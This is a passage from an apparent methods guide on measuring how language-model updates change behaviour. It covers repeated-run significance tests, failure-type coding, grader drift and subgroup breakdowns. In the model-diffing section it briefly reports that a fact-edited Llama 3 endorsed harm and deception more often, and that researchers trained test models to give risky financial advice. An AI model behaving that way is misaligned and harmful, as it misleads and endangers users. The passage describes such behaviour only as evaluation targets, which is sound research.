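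The index uses one measurement error for every question, which is a weakness when answers are scored right or wrong, because those scores vary most when the pass probability is near 0.5. For the Llama pair, any change above 0.167 counts as reliable, which with ten runs means a difference of at least two correct answers. An unchanged question with a pass probability of 0.5 will differ by that much between two sets of ten runs about half the time. Cacioli found that using separate errors for easier and harder questions flagged even more changes, and concluded that the single error is cautious. The calculation above suggests that it is not cautious for questions of medium difficulty.

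Cacioli checked for chance using a permutation null, the amount of apparent change that remains after randomly shuffling the version labels. Qwen improved on 306 questions and deteriorated on 254. In 95% of the shuffles, the count in either direction was at most 299. The improvements barely exceeded that limit and the deteriorations fell below it, so chance might seem to explain the deteriorations.

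However, the result depends on how the labels were shuffled. Cacioli describes the shuffles as "block-level", and the limit of 299 is almost exactly what results if the version labels are swapped for all ten answers to a question together. Such a shuffle keeps the size of every change and randomises only its direction. It can show that deteriorations did not outnumber improvements, but not that they were noise. If the model's chance of answering a question correctly had not changed, its score would almost never go from nine in ten to zero. At least half of Qwen's changed questions moved that far in one direction or the other, so many of the deteriorations are probably real.

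Cacioli's counts for Llama don't match the study's own percentages. The counts are 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, both above the limit of 229. They add up to 591 questions, but churn of 21.3% is only 426. The percentages for the full test give 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below the limit. On those figures, the Llama result is no stronger than the Qwen result.

### Fifty runs per question

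Xu and Wu ran each question 50 times per model, so they could judge each question on its own results. Their 900 questions consisted of 500 on graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA), 100 olympiad mathematics problems (Omni-MATH hard) and the 300 prompts of IFBench. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all of them under the same settings, giving 135,000 answers in total.

For each question, they first applied Fisher's exact test to the counts of right and wrong answers. The test pools the 100 answers, 50 from each model, and calculates how often randomly dividing them between the models would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one. A fall from 50 correct answers to 40 gives a *p*-value of about 0.001, while a fall from 30 to 20 gives about 0.07. Both are drops of 20 percentage points, but the second is much more likely to occur by chance. Unlike a single measurement error for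 all questions, Fisher's test accounts for this difference.

Testing hundreds of questions also produces false alarms. With 500 unchanged questions and a 5% threshold, up to 25 would be expected to look significant by chance. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a form of false-discovery control, which limits the share of false alarms among the flagged questions. It ranks the *m* questions from the smallest *p*-value to the largest, finds the last rank *k* at which the *p*-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and flags every question up to that rank. On average, at most 5% of the flagged questions should be false alarms.

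They also required the pass probability to change by at least 20 percentage points. A question that met both conditions counted as reliably improved or reliably regressed. If the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 20 points of zero, they called the question practically equivalent. They called the rest inconclusive.

The table shows results for five of the nine combinations of update and test, using strict scoring for IFBench and standard scoring for the other two tests.

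| Update | Test | Net change (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
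| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the IFBench score had a net loss of two points, but results changed reliably on 24% of the prompts. An update can also undo changes made by an earlier one. In mathematics, each single update reliably changed the results on 23% or 24% of the problems, but going directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol changed only 15%, so a customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have had fewer changes to deal with.

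Xu and Wu built their permutation null by shuffling individual answers, so it tests whether anything changed at all. They pooled each question's 100 answers, randomly assigned 50 to each side, and repeated the whole classification 1,000 times. In every comparison, the 95th percentile of the rate of reliable changes across shuffles was 0.0%. This rules out the possibility that nothing had changed. It doesn't show that every flagged change is genuine, because when nothing has changed, false-discovery control flags any question in at most about 5% of shuffles. Up to about 23 of the 457 reliable changes across the nine comparisons could be false alarms.

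The results do not depend much on the 20-point threshold. Lowering it to 10 points raised the share of changed IFBench prompts between GPT-5.4 and Sol from 24.0% to 25.7%, and raising it to 25 points cut the share to 21.7%. But small changes are hard to detect even with 50 runs. A question that fails 2% of the time before an update and 10% afterwards would probably count as practically equivalent, even though its failure rate has risen fivefold. A 20-point threshold is far too coarse for a failure that could injure someone.

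Xu and Wu simulated a single run by drawing one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model. The table shows the results of both methods for all nine comparisons.

| Verdict from 50 runs | Single run: positive flip | Single run: negative flip | Single run: no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably improved (255) | 120 | 8 | 127 |
| Reliably regressed (202) | 10 | 87 | 105 |
| Practically equivalent (1,868) | 25 | 26 | 1,817 |
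| Inconclusive (375) | 66 | 54 | 255 |

The single runs produced 175 negative flips, close to the 202 reliable regressions, but only 87 questions were in both groups. More than half of the questions that reliably regressed showed no flip in the single runs, and ten appeared to improve. A developer who read only the 175 negative flips would have missed most of the reliable regressions, and about half of the questions they read would have had no reliable regression.

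### Headroom and the share of changed questions

A question that every version always gets right, or always gets wrong, cannot reveal a change. Xu and Wu therefore took 30 questions from each of eleven candidate tests and ran every question ten times on each of the three models. They counted a question as having headroom if at least one model answered it correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. In each of their three categories, they chose the test with the largest share of such questions: SuperGPQA (43%), IFBench (57%) and Omni-MATH hard (70%). They did not choose the widely used MMLU-Pro, where the share was only 7%.

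The screening did not favour questions that had changed, because Xu and Wu drew the knowledge and mathematics questions at random, used every IFBench prompt, and left the screening runs out of the main results. It did favour difficult tests, so a company whose customers mostly send easy requests should expect fewer changes than the 12% to 24% found here.

The share of questions that changed reliably depends heavily on the denominator. In Cacioli's results for Qwen, 560 questions changed reliably. They make up 28% of the 2,000 questions in the test, but 86% of the 652 left after Cacioli excluded those that both versions always got right or always got wrong. The 28% figure better reflects how much of the test an update affected.

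### Repeated runs of an agent

Repeated runs also work for agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. In July 2026, the AI data company Toloka published *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, which compares GPT-5.5 with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. Each model attempted 711 office workflows, such as handling a refund or a payroll query, five times each. To complete a workflow, the agent had to leave a database in exactly the right state.

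Success fell in all four comparisons. At medium reasoning effort, Sol scored 3.7 points below GPT-5.5 and Terra 8.7 points below. At a higher setting, the gaps were 4.0 and 6.7 points. Toloka averaged the five attempts at each workflow into one score before calculating uncertainty. This matters because five attempts at one refund give less information about refunds in general than one attempt at each of five different refunds. All four falls remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

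Toloka also counted strong flips, in which one version succeeded in at least four of five runs and the other in at most one. There were 123 strong regressions and 30 strong fixes across the four comparisons. An unchanged workflow with a pass probability of 0.5 would show a strong regression about 3.5% of the time, so chance could account for some of them. But chance would produce strong fixes equally often, and there were only 30, so it probably explains no more than about 30 of the regressions.

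The falls may not extend to other lines of business. The workflows came from only six, and when Toloka tested whether the falls would extend to others, the *p*-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.19. Toloka also ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and it acknowledges that an unannounced change in how OpenAI served the models in between could have contributed to the falls. Alternating between the two versions over the same days would remove this doubt, if the old version is still available.

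### Predicting flips without the right answers

Repeated runs can identify which test questions an update broke, but new user requests don't come with a marked right answer. Sheng and Lu asked whether measurements of the models could predict which answers had gone from right to wrong. They studied five updates of small open models on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. A sixth update, from Llama 2 to the much stronger Llama 3, served as a boundary case.

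Some of their signals come from one version alone. The main one, confidence, is the probability the model gives to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of the words it writes. Other signals compare the two versions on the same input. Likelihood drift measures how much the probability of a given text differs between the versions. Token-level KL divergence measures how much their predictions for each next word differ. Representation drift measures how much the model's internal state has changed.

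Because many signals overlap with confidence, Sheng and Lu tested what each added. They fitted a simple statistical model that predicted negative flips from the new version's confidence alone, then added one signal at a time and checked the predictions on questions not used in the fitting. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen negative flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen question that did not flip. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

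No signal worked best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85 for all five updates. On MATH, a set of harder math problems, it scored between 0.57 and 0.68. Adding likelihood drift raised the MATH score by 0.055 to 0.079 for three updates and made almost no difference for the other two. On the programming test HumanEval, adding likelihood drift raised the score by 0.215 for one update and lowered it by 0.112 for another, but each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips on that test. Combining several signals rarely did better than the best single one.

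These scores cover only questions the old version got right, and identifying those requires knowing the correct answers. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, as a company with live requests would have to, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong, which aren't flips. The scores for some comparisons between versions fell less. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the score for likelihood drift on HumanEval fell only from 0.80 to 0.76.

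Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In the most successful of three trials, the cross-version signal identified 29% of the negative flips, while confidence identified none, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points. In the other two trials, using the cross-version signal left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, because the old version gave wrong answers to some requests that the new one would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, whereas a company using this method would have to choose beforehand. It would also need access to both models' internal calculations, which commercial providers do not usually offer.

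Some of the flips Sheng and Lu identified may also have been noise, because they compared only one greedy answer per version. In Rane's experiment, answers were most likely to flip when the model's top two words had close scores. The gap between those scores predicted flips after a restart alone with an AUROC of 0.89, but flips caused by lower precision with an AUROC of only 0.78. A signal based on confidence may therefore be better at finding unstable answers than at finding answers damaged by an update.

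### How many runs are enough

If the developer wants only a total score, repeated runs help less than people tend to expect. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. The variance of a score, which measures its uncertainty, has two parts:

variance = (*σ*² + *μ* / *R*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of problems, *R* is the number of runs of each, *σ*² is the variance of pass probabilities across problems, and *μ* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a problem's pass probability. More runs reduce only the second part, while more problems reduce both. The second part was small because, on average, models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

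But new problems cost money to write and check. If a new problem costs *c*<sub>p</sub> and a run costs *c*<sub>g</sub>, the most economical number of runs is √(*μc*<sub>p</sub> / *σ*²*c*<sub>g</sub>). For these models, five runs would be best only if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs, mainly to estimate the noise. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and repeated runs would be more valuable at higher temperatures.

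The calculation also changes if the developer cares only about a fixed set of cases and not about similar cases outside it. Differences between cases then no longer add uncertainty, so the variance is *μ*/(*NR*), and doubling the runs halves it.

Finding which questions the system has stopped answering correctly takes many more runs. Cacioli recommends at least three per question because three are enough for a reliability of 0.90, but that figure mostly reflects how consistently the runs separate easy questions from hard ones. With three runs per version, even a question that goes from three correct answers to none has a *p*-value of 0.10 under Fisher's test, so no single question can count as significantly changed at the 0.05 level. With four runs, only a complete reversal is significant, with a *p*-value of 0.03 before any correction for testing many questions.

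Fifty runs are affordable for short questions but expensive for long tasks. Xu and Wu's experiment used about 230 million tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. The standard sample-size formula also gives about 100 if the old version's success rate is known and close to 90%. It gives about twice as many if the rate is near 50%, and more still if the developer must also measure the old version. With 100 runs per scenario at $5 to $15 a run, checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for each update. Many agents are far cheaper to run, though. Bhardwaj's 7,605 test runs cost $227, or about three cents each.

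A developer can save money by using sequential testing, which means checking the results after each run and stopping as soon as they are clear enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments this cut the number of runs by 78%. The developer has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who keeps running an ordinary significance test until it gives the desired answer will eventually get it by luck. Bhardwaj also recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail, so that a shortage of runs doesn't count as evidence of safety.

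Another way to reduce the number of runs is to test in two stages, with a few runs of every question and then many more of those that seem to have changed. For 900 questions and two versions, five runs of each would take 9,000 answers. If a fifth of the questions then needed 50 more runs per version, the total would be 27,000 answers, compared with 90,000 for running every question 50 times per version. The final verdict should use only the second-stage runs, because some questions will have reached that stage by chance. This method can miss smaller regressions. If a question's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, it still has about a one in three chance of being answered correctly in all five of the first runs, and it would then never reach the second stage.

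## Sorting failures into types and comparing the mix

Counting right and wrong answers doesn't distinguish between types of failure, however many times the developer repeats the test. Detecting a change from harmless refusals to harmful actions, for example, requires sorting the failures into types, which researchers call coding, and comparing how often each type occurs before and after the update.

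### How to code failures

The team should write the list of types before reading the new version's failures. Otherwise coders may invent types for whatever struck them in the new version and then find that those types have increased. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, a study of user-reported problems with open language models, began its list with a random fifth of the reports. Two researchers labelled these, the research team grouped the labels, and they tried the resulting scheme on further reports until it needed no new types. The final list had 33 symptoms and 27 causes. The researchers wrote definitions and borderline examples for all of them, practised on 50 reports, and then gave each of the 705 reports to two coders working independently. A senior researcher settled the disagreements.

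A list of failure types also needs an "other" category for failures nobody foresaw. The coders in that study marked the cause of 20 reports as unknown. Without such a category, they would have had to put unfamiliar failures into the nearest type, where nobody would notice them. If the "other" category grows after an update, the team should read the failures in it. If they then add a new type, they also have to recode the old version's failures, or the new type will seem to have appeared with the update.

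Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 90% of failures, and each labels 80% of failures as wrong answers and 20% as refusals. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. In the study of user reports, kappa exceeded 0.92. A high kappa means that the coders apply the scheme consistently, but they may still share a misconception. The team should calculate kappa separately for each version, because a scheme built around the old version's failures may not fit the new version's failures well.

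Coders should not know which version produced a failure, because someone who expects the new model to be safer may read a borderline action as an innocent mistake. The usual precaution is to remove names and dates and shuffle the two versions' failures together. The coders of the user reports read each one in full, including the discussion with the software's maintainers, so they would usually have known which model it concerned. Even with the names removed, coders may recognise a version by its style, so it is worth checking whether the blinding worked by asking them afterwards to guess which version wrote each output.

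### Comparing two mixes

Suppose the old and new versions each handled a separate sample of 10,000 requests, and each failed 1,000 times:

| | Wrong answers | Refusals | Harmful actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| New version | 500 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |

The error rate is 10% for both. The standard test of whether the mix has changed is the chi-square test, which compares each count with the count expected if both versions had the same mix. Here the expected counts are 600, 200 and 200 for each version:

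chi-square = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected = 16.7 + 0 + 50 + 16.7 + 0 + 50 = 133.3

With two versions and three types, the statistic has 2 degrees of freedom and would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. A value of 133.3 practically rules out chance.

Chi-square measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change. With a tenth as many failures in the same proportions, it would be only 13.3. The size is easier to read from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

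½ × (|0.5 − 0.7| + |0.2 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.1|) = 0.2

A fifth of the failures would have to change type to turn the old mix into the new one. This share, the distance between the two mixes, is rarely zero even if nothing has changed. Two samples of 1,000 failures from the same mix would differ by about 0.02 on average, and two samples of 100 by about 0.07.

Neither measure accounts for the severity of each type. If the change had been reversed, with harmful actions falling from 300 to 100, both results would be the same. To include severity, the team gives each type a weight and adds up the weights of all the failures. If a harmful action has ten times the weight of a wrong answer or a refusal, the weighted total rises from 1,900 (700 + 200 + 10 × 100) to 3,700 (500 + 200 + 10 × 300).

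People will disagree about whether ten is the right weight. It hardly matters in this example, because the total rises for any weight above one. In other cases, the conclusion depends on the weight. An update that removes 300 wrong answers and adds 30 harmful actions is an improvement only if a harmful action counts for less than ten wrong answers. The team should choose its weights before seeing the results and publish the weight at which the conclusion would change, so that readers with other priorities can judge for themselves.

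### When both versions ran on the same cases

The chi-square test assumes that the two sets of failures come from separate samples. If both versions ran on the same cases, each case contributes to both rows and the assumption fails. The developer should instead make a square table, with the old version's outcome for each case down the side and the new version's along the top. The outcomes should include "correct" so that the table also counts cases that started or stopped failing.

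The Stuart–Maxwell test checks whether each outcome has the same total before and after the update. Bowker's test checks whether, for every pair of outcomes, as many cases moved in one direction as in the other. If *n*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of cases that went from outcome *i* to outcome *j*:

Bowker's statistic = sum over all pairs of (*n*<sub>ij</sub> − *n*<sub>ji</sub>)² / (*n*<sub>ij</sub> + *n*<sub>ji</sub>)

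Suppose the same 1,000 cases failed in both versions, and the only change was that 200 wrong answers became harmful actions. Bowker's statistic is then 200²/200 = 200, which is stronger evidence than the 133.3 from separate samples.

Bowker's test can detect changes that leave the total for every type the same. If 100 wrong answers become refusals, 100 refusals become harmful actions and 100 harmful actions become wrong answers, the Stuart–Maxwell statistic is zero and Bowker's is 300. But if 100 wrong answers become harmful actions and 100 harmful actions become wrong answers, both statistics are zero. With only two outcomes, both tests are the same as McNemar's, which also cannot detect changes that cancel out in this way. To detect such changes, the developer has to count the cases that changed type and compare the count with a baseline from repeated runs.

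### Shares always add up to 100%

The shares of each failure type add up to 100%, so reducing one type raises the share of every other type. Suppose an update halves the 700 wrong answers but doesn't change the 200 refusals or 100 harmful actions. Harmful actions rise from 10% to 15% of failures, and a chi-square test comparing the mix before and after gives 44, even though no type of failure has become more common.

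The study of user reports describes a shift from crashes towards subtler faults between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The share of reports about incorrect output rose from 14.0% to 29.4%, but the total number of reports fell by 68%. The published percentages fit 107 reports for Llama 2 and 34 for Llama 3, so the number of reports about incorrect output fell from 15 to 10. By the same arithmetic, reports caused by defects in the software itself did rise, but only from 5 to 9, while their share went from 4.7% to 26.5%.

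Counts can also be misleading if one version was used more. In the earlier example, harmful actions rose from 100 to 300 while each version handled 10,000 requests, so their rate rose from 1% to 3%. If the new version had handled 30,000 requests, the rate of harmful actions would have stayed at 1%, and wrong answers would have fallen from 7% of requests to 1.7%. The shares, the chi-square and the total variation distance would be the same in both cases. A table of failure types therefore needs the share, the count and the exposure for each version. The ratio between two types is also useful, because fixing a third type doesn't affect it.

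### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A well-known dispute over an updated language model was largely about types of failure. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Fortune (2023) reported these figures as success rates on a single number, 17077, but the test used 500 different numbers.

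Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) noted in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 because those are easy to spot. The March version almost always called these numbers prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. In their view, GPT-4 had been guessing all along and had switched its default answer rather than lost an ability.

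A test with equal numbers of primes and hard composites could have missed this swap entirely. Suppose the March version calls 97.6% of all numbers prime, whatever they are, and the June version calls 2.4% of them prime. On 500 primes and 500 composites:

| | Composites called prime | Primes called composite | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 488 | 12 | 500 |
| June | 12 | 488 | 500 |

Accuracy is 50% both times, but false negatives (primes called composite) have replaced nearly all the false positives (composites called prime), and at least 476 of the 1,000 answers have changed from right to wrong.

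Chen and colleagues later revised their study, adding 500 composites drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. On the expanded set of 1,000 questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The figures below are percentages of all the questions.

| | Composites called prime | Primes called composite | No clear answer | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 14.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 16.0 |
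| GPT-4, June | 0.1 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.8 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 15.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 23.8 |

The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. Only about one composite in twenty in that range has no factor below 30. Most of the rest are easier. For example, the March version rejected 16,450 as a prime because it is even. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that the versions were equally bad therefore holds for hard composites, but the March version was better on ordinary ones. Part of its advantage came from working in steps, since asking it to do so raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow that instruction and usually replied with a single word.

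In the GPT-3.5 rows, failures fell by more than half, but the share of questions on which the model called a composite number prime almost doubled. The update raised accuracy by 27 points but left anyone who used the model to screen for primes, and cared mainly about false positives, worse off. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

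### Strict and loose scoring

Scoring the same outputs under two rules is an easy way to separate one type of failure from the rest. Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4 50 easy programming problems and submitted its replies to a website that runs the code. The site accepted 52% of the March replies and 10% of the June ones. Most of the June failures came from quotation marks and labels that the model had added around its code. After the researchers removed the added text, the March score was still 52%, but the June score was 70%. From March to June, wrong programs fell from 24 to 15, while correct programs in an unusable format rose from 0 to 30.

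The comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on IFBench, where the score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring and 0.04 under loose scoring, follows a similar pattern. Xu and Wu also published the number of failures of each type among the 15,000 replies from each model:

| | Wrong | Format only | Refusals | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4,528 | 771 | 5 | 5,304 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4,534 | 1,352 | 3 | 5,889 |

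The number of wrong answers rose by six, but their share of all failures fell from 85% to 77%, entirely because format failures rose faster. An ordinary chi-square test on these counts would overstate the certainty of this shift, because the 15,000 replies come from only 300 prompts.

A developer who invents the looser rule only after seeing a bad result can explain away almost any regression as a matter of format.

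### Changes by subject area

A developer can also sort cases by subject, which needs no coders if the test already labels its questions. In Cacioli's study, Llama lost accuracy in physics and Qwen lost accuracy in law. The ratio of reliable improvements to reliable deteriorations was 0.66 for Llama in physics and 0.80 for Qwen in law. Using a chi-square test, Cacioli found that the mix of improved, unchanged and deteriorated questions differed among the four subjects for both updates (*p* < 0.001). The association was modest, with a Cramér's V, which rescales chi-square to run from 0 to 1, of 0.12 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen.

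This test shows that the subjects fared differently, but it would give the same kind of result if all four had improved at different rates. The evidence that physics and law got worse is therefore weaker than the *p*-values make it look. Cacioli also considers whether the losses are only regression toward the mean, since a model's score can only fall on questions it always got right. He rejects this as the full explanation because the two model families got worse in different subjects. That is suggestive, but the old Llama and the old Qwen may have started with high scores in different subjects, and regression could then have lowered each model's scores in different subjects.

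Results for subjects with few questions need particular caution. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the score on Xu and Wu's knowledge test rose by 2.3 points overall but fell by 3.2 points on the 57 medical questions and by 27.5 points on military science. The test had only four military science questions, too few to judge the subject by, even with 50 runs of each.

### Finding differences that nobody listed

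Coders can count only the failure types on their list, plus any new types they notice among the failures marked "other". Several recent methods use language models to propose differences between two versions' outputs, and the better ones then test those proposals on new data.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) sort prompts into groups by topic. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes how the two versions differ. A second model then reads responses to prompts that weren't used to write the description. Without being told which version wrote each response, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of one version or the other. The description counts as validated if the two versions' scores differ significantly after false-discovery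 control for the number of descriptions tested.

To check the method, the team gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a personality. They tried 36 personalities four times each, and at least one validated description identified the personality every time. The method also found few differences when there were few to find. The team compared Llama 2 with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 descriptions passed validation. On prompts about people and other named subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, and most of those described vaguer and less accurate answers.

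A third comparison shows why open-ended searching is worthwhile. Changing ten facts inside a Llama 3 model barely changed its answers to yes-or-no questions about its attitudes. In longer answers to the same kind of prompt, 41 of 135 descriptions passed. The edited model kept bringing up politics in Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edited facts were about that region. It also endorsed harm and deception more often.

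Validation here shows only that a description helps tell the versions apart, so a long description can pass when only one of its clauses is true. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) therefore added a direct count in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave 1,000 prompts from real conversations to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and both methods they were comparing produced the hypothesis that the newer preview used more tables. A simple text search confirmed this, finding tables in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's.

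Kempf and colleagues also tried to recover two behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Both methods detected that one model gave risky financial advice, although this appeared in only 3.4% of the comparisons. Neither detected that the other model assumed its user was a woman, because the assumption almost never showed in its replies to these prompts. A method that uses only outputs can't detect a difference that the prompts don't bring out, and rare failures are easy to miss for the same reason.

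Other tools start from failures instead of all outputs. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) describes a way to generate error categories automatically and checks them against categories that people assigned. In one comparison, a "pro" model scored 4.8 points higher than the "flash" model from the same family, and the tool attributed the gap to fewer calculation errors and fewer cases of unfinished reasoning. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups failed questions by meaning and tracks which groups disappear or persist in the model's next generation.

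These methods are best used to add types to the list. Someone still has to decide whether a proposed difference is a failure, since some changes, such as more frequent tables, may be welcome. The team should then count the new type in fresh outputs from both versions, because the difference will look larger than it is in the outputs where it was first found.

### When the grader is updated too

Many teams now use a language model to grade or classify the outputs, and that model gets updated too. In the worked example, the entire shift was 200 failures moving from "wrong answer" to "harmful action". A stricter grader could produce the same shift even if the system hadn't changed.

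Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured how much LLM graders change when only the model is replaced and the grading prompt stays fixed. The graders rate a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and people had already rated the same pairs. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under a simple prompt, exact agreement with the human ratings fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one collection and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. The same update slightly improved agreement under a second prompt, which breaks the judgement into a series of questions.

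The negative flip rate under the simple prompt was 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the old model's correct ratings, but it must be a share of all ratings. About 58% of the old ratings were correct, and losing 28% of those would lower agreement by only 16 points, less than the fall of 20 or more that they report. The new grader therefore got wrong nearly half of the ratings that the old one got right. Smaller updates had lower rates, such as 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Some of that 2.3% may be noise, because the team used repeated runs to check only that the totals were stable.

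Yu and colleagues then sorted the regressions in the Gemini Flash family into types. Under the simple prompt, the largest type was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail (31.3%). Under the question-based prompt, it was scoring marginally relevant passages as irrelevant (33.3%), and in another 18.3% the final score contradicted the model's own reasoning. This coding breaks most of the rules above. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under study, did the sorting, and its input identified the wrong ratings and the version that had made them. The researchers merged its categories afterwards and checked 50 cases by hand. Some types also overlap, such as "overly strict interpretation" and "overly strict relevance threshold". The results are useful for suggesting what to look for, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

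A new grader can also fail in ways that an average score would not show. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 stopped distinguishing between proposals and gave 93% of them the same score, though it too looked more lenient than its previous version, 3.1. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal. The set of proposals in the top 30% changed by 59%, but Zhang and Yang attribute only 14 percentage points of that to the new version, because the old Mistral was already inconsistent between runs.

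They recommend running about 200 trial gradings on proposals of known quality before switching graders. If the new grader is only stricter or more lenient, the team can adjust the scores. If it ranks the proposals differently, the team has to regrade the old outputs or keep the old grader. If it gives nearly every proposal the same score, the team should not use it. Changes in strictness seem to be common. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, all five version changes shifted the grader's strictness by more than chance would explain, according to a permutation test.

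The simplest safeguard is to keep the grader fixed while the system changes. If the provider has retired the old grader, the team can run the new one on saved outputs from the old system. Suppose the old grader found 100 harmful actions in the old system's outputs, the new grader finds 250 in the same outputs, and it finds 300 in the new system's outputs. The apparent increase is 200, of which 150 comes from the change of grader and 50 from the change of system. People who don't know which grader gave which label should review a random sample of the 150 to find out whether the old grader missed real harm or the new one is flagging harmless actions.

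## Breaking results down by the people affected

An update can leave both the number and the types of failure unchanged while moving the failures from one group of people to another. Suppose a system handles 8,000 cases from group A and 2,000 from group B, and the developer compares it before and after an update:

| | Old failures | Old rate | New failures | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (8,000 cases) | 800 | 10% | 600 | 7.5% |
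| Group B (2,000 cases) | 200 | 10% | 400 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |

The failure rate in group B has doubled, but group A is four times as large, so a 2.5-point fall in A offsets the 10-point rise in B.

### Comparing the change in each group

The team should choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing people up will find a group whose results got worse. The list should include combinations of traits, such as older women, since a group's average can hide differences within it. The team then calculates the change in each group's error rate.

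It is tempting to test each group separately and conclude that the update affected them differently if one change is significant and the other isn't. But a change in a small group may miss significance only because the group is small. The team should instead test for an interaction between group and version, which means comparing the two changes directly. In the example, the changes differ by 10 − (−2.5) = 12.5 points. If each version handled a separate sample of cases, the standard error of that difference is:

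√(sum of rate × (1 − rate) / cases, over both groups and both versions) = 1.2 points

The difference is more than ten standard errors, and anything above 1.96 would be significant at the 5% level.

To compare several groups, statisticians usually fit two regression models to the failures. The first assumes the update has the same effect on every group, and the second lets the effect vary. A likelihood-ratio test then checks whether the second model improves the fit by more than chance would explain. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) used this kind of test to check whether a model's predictions meant the same thing in different groups. It typically tested five ways of grouping the veterans and applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, a team that tests 20 separate, unchanged groups has a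 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

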